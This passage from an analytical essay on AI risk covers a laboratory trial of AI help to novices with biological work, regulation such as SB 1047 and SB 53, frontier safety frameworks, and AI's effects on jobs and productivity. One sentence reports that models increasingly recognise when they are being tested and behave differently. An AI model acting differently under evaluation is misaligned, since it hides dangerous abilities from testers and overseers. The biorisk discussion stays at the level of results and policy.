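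The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to check what they had done. Many had requested the right components among several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began laboratory work with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Sixty people with AI requested materials. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis suggests that a good part of the difficulty lies in planning at the computer, where AI has been improving quickly, rather than in laboratory work.

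Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, and it might, but correct advice removes only one obstacle. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed.

Any trial of this kind takes so long that the models it tests become dated before the results appear. Companies launched four leading models while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. The project cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quick written tests of each new model. It accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so the approach would not work for open-weight models.

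Newer developer reports have not yet filled the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials were at an early stage.

Reflection compared its model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, which is a sensible way to test whether releasing one more model adds to the danger. But if each new model gave novices 20% more help than the last, a difference too small for such a trial to detect, they would have about two and a half times as much help after five releases, even though no trial had found a significant increase. So someone also has to keep measuring against a fixed baseline.

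### How long the physical steps delay an attack

People who expect a long delay can point to history as well as to Active Site's trial. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks in 50 years, or about one in 5,800. The median number of deaths was zero. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with a pathogen. A better chatbot may therefore shorten only part of the delay between a capable model and an attack.

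Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, think this view understates the risk. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object to treating all practical knowledge as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require mostly the basic skills.

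Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be harder. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks in up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The basic skills may be quick to learn one at a time, but getting them all right in the same project is much harder. Models also do well on written tests of diagnosing unfamiliar failures, the skill that takes people years to learn.

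After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This estimate covered both deliberate and accidental outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. However, they made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, and may have overcorrected after overestimating the first result.

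Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast of a very large outbreak then rose to 0.7%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the original estimate. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the extra risk is an expected loss of $4 billion a year. If there is a 10% chance that current models already help novices this much, safeguards that removed the whole effect would be worth up to $400 million a year, and safeguards that removed half of it up to $200 million. These figures are rough and take the forecasters' guesses at face value, but they show why a company might reasonably act on a possibility it thinks is unlikely.

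Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found much higher estimates when they surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from weapons and cyberattacks combined, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. The forecasters' 0.2% a year amounts to about 1% over five years. Much of the difference may arise because the survey included hacking, counted financial losses above $100 billion, and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. The survey's figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of biological risk alone.

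### What an absence of attacks shows

The other view is that a quiet period is very weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event. Suppose the true chance of a very large outbreak is 0.2% a year. The chance of seeing none in three years is 99.4%. If AI made such an outbreak ten times as likely, the chance of seeing none would still be 94%. An observer who waited three years would very likely see no outbreak in either case, and the first clear sign that the risk had risen might be an outbreak.

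Smaller attempts could give some warning. The 36 attacks over 50 years average about 0.7 a year. If attacks occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in three years is 12%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would fall to about 1%. A long period without even minor attempts would therefore be weak evidence that AI was not encouraging many more people to try. It would be weaker evidence about a single competent group, and no evidence about a plot still in preparation.

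*AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic acknowledged users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, though many scientists think existing protections are adequate. Asking a question is far from carrying out an attack, and some of these users may have been curious or testing the filters. But developers can track whether such questions become more frequent or more expert before any attack happens, though only for models running on their own servers.

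The British government's AI Security Institute has also seen models improve at the planning stage. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably write scientific procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A lack of written instructions is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, though a novice may still be unable to carry them out, as Active Site's trial showed.

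Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026, after one of Anthropic's models had shown that AI could seriously endanger computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". He added that the most severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse.

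Unlike Amodei's 2023 warning, this gives no dates. Progress in hacking is some evidence that models can carry out long technical projects, but it is less useful for predicting when a biological attack might happen, because laboratory results come back much more slowly. The attacker's advantage is a reason to prepare early even if the danger is years away, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than changing a chatbot's filters. By early December 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of the newer models on the scale of Active Site's.

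## Late 2024 and 2025: policies designed to work without a known date

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, or by the end of April 2026. The company had warned in 2023 of serious risks within two to three years and now thought those risks were substantially closer, but it admitted that it didn't know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

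Its evidence was a year of rapid progress. In October 2023 an Anthropic model could solve 2% of a set of real programming problems, and a year later a newer one could solve 49%. On a set of hard science questions, the best score rose from 39% to 77% in ten months, close to human experts' 81%. Anthropic conceded that models still gave "relatively small" uplift compared with existing software and the internet, though the uplift was growing quickly. These figures show that models were improving fast at code and written science, but not why governments had eighteen months rather than three years.

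### California's veto

A month earlier, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the most ambitious American attempt at such a law, Senate Bill 1047. The bill had passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it would have made developers liable in some circumstances if their models contributed to "critical harms" such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and used 10^26 operations in training. It would also have covered anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying one.

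Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that cost and computing power are poor guides to danger because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A law aimed only at the largest models could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

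The objection to thresholds based on size was sound, as it was for Biden's reporting rule, and the bill's provision for modified models did not fully answer it. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Even at 1%, further training of a $100 million model would cost $1 million, a tenth of what an outside group would have had to spend before the bill applied to it.

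Newsom's concern with the setting in which AI is used is less convincing when the worry is misuse, because a criminal can use the same chatbot as a student. Anthropic argued a month later that nobody can anticipate every use of a general product. Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable, but the evidence might come too late to prevent harm.

### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio's team named this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025). Acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make prevention impossible if AI abilities suddenly leap ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), an expert review for the state, quoted the passage at length.

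In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that early measures might do harm, or become entrenched even though they don't work. Good evidence had also become harder to get because models more often recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. But several governments had begun to require safety disclosures and incident reports, though it was too early to tell how useful these would be.

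Forecasts of AI progress offer legislators little help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, describes two large surveys of AI experts. In one year, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

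The table shows the choice a government faces. "Early" means before a government that waited for clear evidence could have a measure working.

| | Harm comes early | Harm comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Some protection is in place, if the measure works | Years of cost for little benefit, and perhaps a bad rule that is hard to repeal |
| Wait | The harm arrives before any protection | The government saves money and can design a better rule |

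Suppose a rule costs developers $200 million a year, and a government that waits would adopt it three years later. Acting now then costs an extra $600 million. Suppose also that an early attack would cause $20 billion of damage and that the rule would prevent a quarter of it. Acting now is worthwhile if

chance of early harm > extra cost ÷ (damage × share prevented)

With these invented numbers, the chance of early harm has to be above 12% to justify the rule. If the rule would prevent only a twentieth of the damage, because nobody yet knows which tests to require, that threshold rises to 60%. Doubts about whether a measure works can therefore matter as much as doubts about when the harm will occur.

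Acting early makes most sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible, when protection takes years to build, and when the measure is inexpensive and easy to undo. Waiting makes more sense when good evidence will come soon, a government can respond quickly, and a premature rule would be expensive or permanent. Sarma and colleagues point out that some harms of premature regulation are hard to see. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, prevent defensive uses of AI, or keep an unknown number of research projects from starting.

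They also warn that the possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the example above, damage of $20 trillion would make acting now worthwhile even if its probability were only about one in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the calculation can't guide decisions at that scale.

### Safeguards triggered by ability

Under an if-then commitment, a developer adds safeguards if a model reaches a set capability threshold, so the policy does not need to name a date. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards this way for biology in 2025. Anthropic, which has had such a policy since September 2023, describes the approach as proportionate, because a developer takes on burdensome safeguards only when its models are capable enough to need them, and as iterative, because the developer keeps measuring and revising.

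At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish policies of this kind, often called frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks differ a good deal in how developers are to respond to risk. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta's framework rules out releasing a model with "High" risk and stops development if the risk is "Critical". OpenAI's framework halts development at "Critical" until the safeguards are good enough.

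These commitments rely on measurements instead of forecasts, which is an improvement because people can repeat and check a measurement. But tests can still miss some of what a model can do (the elicitation gap), so a model may already be past a threshold when its developer adds the safeguards.

A company may not keep its promise, either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of these frameworks is largely untested in the real world, and that they may not hold under pressure. According to a November 2025 update to Bengio's report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Weight security matters because a thief with the weights can go on improving the model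 indefinitely.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In spring 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments plan around the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer.

She argued against trying to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Controls on a fixed danger, such as help with making smallpox, would therefore have to cover more people and smaller machines over time, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

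*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner's examples of how to use the buffer include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping critical infrastructure operators prepare for AI-driven attacks. Governments could lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the open release of new capabilities or by spotting them sooner.

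The second of these matters because nobody can use a buffer before they know it has begun:

usable buffer = date of wide availability − date someone recognises the capability

If open-weight models trail the best ones by 12 months and testers recognise a dangerous ability after four, eight months remain to prepare before open-weight models have it. If the lag is only three months, the ability is already widely available when testers find it. Bengio and colleagues, using data from 2025, put the lag at about a year, while the Singapore Consensus of 2026 cites an estimate of about three months. A few months might be enough to patch widely used software, but not to build a vaccine factory.

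Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no large effect, so she may have been early. That mistake would do little harm, because better disease monitoring is useful in any case. But if progress is very fast, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also recognised that someone might suddenly find a way to make widely available models much better at hacking. That capability would have no buffer, because the overhang would be in models that people had already downloaded.

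### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on tracking capabilities. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that even a company's announcement of AGI would not be "an actionable event". In their view, no single level of ability has special significance, and a system's effects depend on how people use it and the obstacles they face.

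*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for policies that build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, a laboratory that screens DNA orders makes an attack harder whether the attacker learned from an AI model or a textbook, and whether the attack comes next year or in ten years.

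Their main precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Their contrasting example is the restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, which the US government eventually rolled back. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

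Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly, but they don't make the same claim about misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to reorganise. They accept that the early internet favoured attackers for a time, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They think limits on access might help in the short run but would gain only a few months.

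Resilience measures do not depend on knowing when a harm will arrive, but choosing between them still requires some forecasting. A government that can afford only one of vaccine research and better hospital software has to judge which danger is more likely or more urgent. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of these measures work against AI-related threats. Because the benefits are spread across society, each organisation has a reason to leave the expense to others. New industry-linked funding amounted to only tens of millions of dollars.

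Kapoor and Narayanan argue, plausibly, that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They may be right that governments should build resilience, but their explanation gives little reason to expect that governments will. The proposal does at least have support from people who disagree about the size of the danger. In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also called for investment in resilience to biological and cyber attacks, "wherever the capability originates".

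### Measures that help at any speed

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had written about GPT-4's overhang in 2023, supported policies that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. In March 2025, he listed several of these "no regret" measures in *Import AI 405*: independent organisations to test models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

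He then asked whether they would be enough if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". A government that expected such rapid progress might want much more extreme security, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, or dramatic public demonstrations of what AI could do in the wrong hands. If the forecast were wrong, he thought, heavy security would slow research and make life unpleasant for staff, compulsory tests could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, and alarming demonstrations of dangers that never appeared would make people ignore later warnings.

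Five months earlier, Clark's company, Anthropic, had called for legislation within eighteen months. The positions are compatible, because Anthropic had asked for published safety policies and a way to verify them rather than compulsory outside tests. But they show that the deadline was based on little certainty.

No-regret measures can still reduce the damage from waiting too long. Suppose a government without trained testers needs three years to put a rule into effect, while a government with them needs one. If an attack is equally likely in each year, the second government's risk of an attack before the rule takes effect is about two-thirds lower. It still has to decide to use the testers, and they can't stop an attack by themselves.

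Sarma and colleagues suggest that security policy should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous AI capability, even if few people have access to it, while help for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes as they happen. That seems sensible, but payments and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so governments would have to build them before the job losses appear.

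### What became law

The European Union and California both made safety frameworks part of their rules in 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI. A code of practice published in 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta.

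In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a less demanding California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the frameworks must also cover models a company uses only internally, which gives outsiders some view of the release gap. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it's still unclear what counts as a violation.

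Some of these duties continue after a model's release. The EU code requires signatories to monitor models in use and revise their risk assessments when they learn something important. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes computing power used in later training. The incident reports should reveal some abilities that testers missed, although often only after someone has used them to do harm.

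California's law does less about an ability that a user discovers in an unchanged model, for instance by building a better scaffold. Whether the developer must then test the model again depends largely on what it committed to in its own framework, so a developer that committed to little may have no duty to retest.

### How frameworks treat later improvements

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best available promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

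Frameworks did especially poorly on several criteria that matter for a capabilities overhang:

| What the framework should cover | Best score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| How improvements after training affect test results | 50% (Anthropic and Microsoft) | 7 of 12 |
| How often to repeat tests | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Changes in outside conditions, such as cheaper elicitation | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
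| How to find new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |

Microsoft promises to retest models at least every six months to see what new tools and further training have added. That is among the best commitments in the review, and most of the other frameworks set no regular schedule. Even after six months, though, an attacker could buy about six times as many tokens for the same money if prices fell fortyfold a year, as OpenAI estimated.

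The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so they may understate the precautions of a company that tests carefully but publishes little, or overstate those of one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. The comparison with nuclear power is harsh because that industry had decades to develop its standards. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. These limitations do little to excuse the missing promises on retesting, since other AI companies had already shown that such promises were possible.

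### Whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

AI companies can profit from talk of how powerful their products are. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that companies have "enormous incentives" to declare that they have built AGI, because doing so may support their market share and valuations. They were discussing boasts, but a warning that a model could soon help someone build a weapon also advertises the model.

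Regulation can also benefit an established company if smaller rivals find it harder to comply. Anthropic wanted governments to require published policies similar to the one it had adopted a year earlier. It later scored highest in SaferAI's review, so it would probably have found such a law easier to comply with than most of its competitors would.

Anthropic replied to several of these concerns in its call for regulation. It wanted tests that would quickly identify models too weak to cause a catastrophe, so that regulation could leave them alone. It said the law should treat open-weight models differently only if tests showed a difference in risk. It argued that voluntary policies were not enough because neither the public nor legislators could verify that any company, including Anthropic, was following its own.

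The charge of self-interest doesn't fit the fight over SB 1047 well. Gluck reported that Anthropic was positive about the bill overall, while OpenAI was among those who resisted it. Both companies trained very large models, so commercial position alone doesn't explain why they differed. The $100 million threshold would also have put the main burden on the largest developers rather than on start-ups. Anthropic's admission that the uplift was still small is hard to explain as marketing.

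The better evidence for the critics is that some companies promise less than their own warnings seem to require. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version.

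Even so, a company that sincerely fears its own technology might write a clause like Anthropic's, because holding back alone could lose it customers to a less careful rival. That risk is a reason for binding rules on everyone, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's dates are right. Independent tests, such as Active Site's laboratory trial and the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, are better evidence, and their results have not all agreed.

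## Job losses: the forecasts of 2025 and the employment record since

Dario Amodei also estimated, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published on 28 May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

The US labour force is about 170 million, and unemployment was a little over 4% when Amodei spoke, so a rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work. He said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability, so the estimate can't strictly turn out false. But it will have been a poor guide to what happened if unemployment is still near 4% in May 2030 and graduates are finding office jobs as before.

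The first six months of the period have passed without such a rise, which is only slight evidence against his forecast. If someone had given it a 50% chance of coming true at some point in the four years, with every month equally likely, six months without a rise would lower that to about 47%.

Amodei reasoned that models kept getting better at office tasks and that firms would soon have them do the work themselves. People were mostly using Anthropic's models for help with their work, but he expected that to change in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios wrote that employers might first stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff. If that is right, an early sign should be new graduates having trouble finding work, well before there are mass layoffs.

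### The abilities people leave unused

A model that could do someone's job doesn't put them out of work until an employer uses it that way. *Придется жить на пособия*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, describes a March 2026 study by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. Models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but people were using them for only 33%. The economists found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though employers had slowed their hiring of young people.

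In *Ending the capability overhang*, OpenAI argued for closing this adoption gap because it would not disappear on its own and might widen. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries could pull ahead while others fell behind in ways that would be hard to reverse.

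The evidence came from OpenAI, which measured how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting its reasoning tokens. A heavy user of the $20-a-month Plus plan (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore seem to send a little over twice as many messages, and harder ones. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many tokens per person as the lagging ones.

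These figures compare users with one another, not with what the models could do, and OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Someone with simple questions does not need long reasoning. OpenAI also reported that 19% of active users on its plan for large companies had never tried data analysis, but Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that their work may not require it. Heise adds that nobody can derive a productivity effect from such numbers. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which users of the advanced features reported saving more time, but their jobs may already have been better suited to AI.

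OpenAI acknowledges a further problem with the country comparison. A $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in a poorer country, so only the keener users there will subscribe. This may partly explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of advanced reasoning.

OpenAI's remedy consisted largely of its own products. It offered governments ChatGPT for schools and universities, training certificates, support for start-ups, and help with health, cybersecurity and disasters, and it already had partnerships with 11 countries. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* presented the free version of ChatGPT, which carries advertising, as part of the answer. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, was open about the commercial side, writing in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI would be the company that turned research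 into useful products. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reported that OpenAI was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month. The gap may still be real, but a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to recommend that people use more of it.

In *How will OpenAI compete*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that talk of a capability gap looked like "a way to avoid saying that you don’t have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that people want enough to keep using. He notes that ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but that only 5% of users paid and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT in a given week.

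Evans's figures mostly cover consumers, and employers may behave differently. According to UNIAN, AI already covers about 75% of programmers' tasks, which suggests that demand is strong where a product suits the work. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that countries with low adoption were catching up by the second quarter of 2026, although this finding measures how many people use ChatGPT rather than how much they do with it.

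OpenAI describes the gap as lost growth. The gap also delays the point at which employers can manage without workers in exposed jobs. OpenAI wants people to progress "from asking questions to delegating tasks", which is much the same shift that Amodei expected to lead to job losses.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are the best evidence so far that AI is affecting employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, on millions of American workers. It compares occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, and tracks each age group month by month.

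The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, from August 2025, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to other workers. Employers had adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay, mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. By June 2026, the employment gap between exposed young workers and their less exposed peers was 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses.

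The 19% gap is measured relative to less exposed young people, so it isn't the share of exposed jobs that have gone. If employment of less exposed young people grew by 5% over the period, employment in the exposed group fell by 15%. If employment of the less exposed grew by 10%, the fall was 11%. There may have been no dismissals, since an employer can shrink a young workforce by hiring fewer graduates.

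The group is also small. If it would normally make up 2% of American workers, a 19% shortfall is about 0.4% of all jobs. Even if everyone affected were looking for work without success, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The gap grew by about 6 points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach roughly 45% by May 2030, close to the half of entry-level jobs that Amodei predicted would be lost. But on the same assumption about the size of the group, this would add less than one point to unemployment, so his forecast for entry-level jobs could nearly come true even if his unemployment forecast failed badly. This projection is a straight line through only two points, and the revised study may not be strictly comparable with the first.

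The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for broader effects by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations changes. It measures the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier mix. In October 2025 it reported that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations was stable, and updates over the following months showed similar results. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a shift affecting 0.4% of workers would barely change a measure that covers all workers.

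### Interest rates and other explanations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the Stanford result to interest rates, while other critics cited overhiring, remote work and noise left by the pandemic. The starting point matters because a company that normally employs 100 young programmers, but had 120 in late 2022, would show a 17% fall just by returning to its normal level.

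Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) replied that the pattern had intensified since the first paper, and that it remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work and when the technology industry is excluded. The effects of overhiring in 2021 should be fading, and the Federal Reserve cut rates several times between September 2024 and December 2025, but the gap kept widening. That makes AI a more likely cause than it was a year ago. Controls for interest rates are imperfect, though, because a firm that finds borrowing expensive may cancel the new projects it would have staffed with junior workers.

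Other evidence points the opposite way. *Έρευνα*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews, describes research by the Economic Innovation Group, a think-tank, which found that young workers in exposed fields were doing better than those in less exposed work such as fitness and roofing. The article also quotes the economist Jed Kolko, who concluded that all the important questions about AI and the labour market remain unanswered. His conclusion is a little too strong, since the evidence rules out a large rise in unemployment so far.

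The unemployment rate can nevertheless be misleading. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that job creation and labour-force growth had both been close to zero over the previous year. If neither the number of jobs nor the labour force grows, the unemployment rate stays the same, but people looking for a first job still suffer because few employers are hiring.

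The AI boom also reduces unemployment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), formerly chief economic adviser to President Barack Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP. Because he assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, he estimates that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

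So if AI had also eliminated 0.4% of jobs, as in the example above, the two effects would nearly cancel out. Steady unemployment is compatible with modest losses of that size, but not with losses near 10%. Furman adds that the boom pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment, so AI and interest rates are not entirely separate explanations. Some people may have lost work because AI companies' demand for investment made borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

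McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has been more cautious than Amodei. In July 2026, he published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

### How much more people get done with AI

If firms were using AI to do the same work with fewer people, output per hour should be rising. But a careful 2025 study by METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR recruited 16 of them to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

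METR's update in February 2026 suggested that this had changed. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. Many participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, and began redesigning the experiment.

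The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current models. But the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by almost 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys, including OpenAI's, in which workers or executives estimate the time AI saves.

Economists also disagree about national productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, thinks an AI-driven rise has begun, after productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He describes the path as a J-curve. When a firm adopts AI, it first spends time and money retraining staff and changing procedures, so its measured productivity may dip before it climbs.

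In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and called the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The Federal Reserve economists make the stronger case about 2025, because firms that hardly use AI can't owe much of their growth to it. They also expect that most of the transition is still to come.

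### Decades of reorganisation, or agents that take whole jobs

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the change will take decades. In a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on* (Narayanan, 2026), he divided it into four stages: better models, products built on them, early use, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change. He argued that adaptation is the slowest stage and has not really begun, even in software.

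His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work. They took about 40 years to find a better layout, in which they could put power wherever they needed it and arrange the work around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire people differently. Rinehart (2026) described the same history to the US Senate's banking committee in June.

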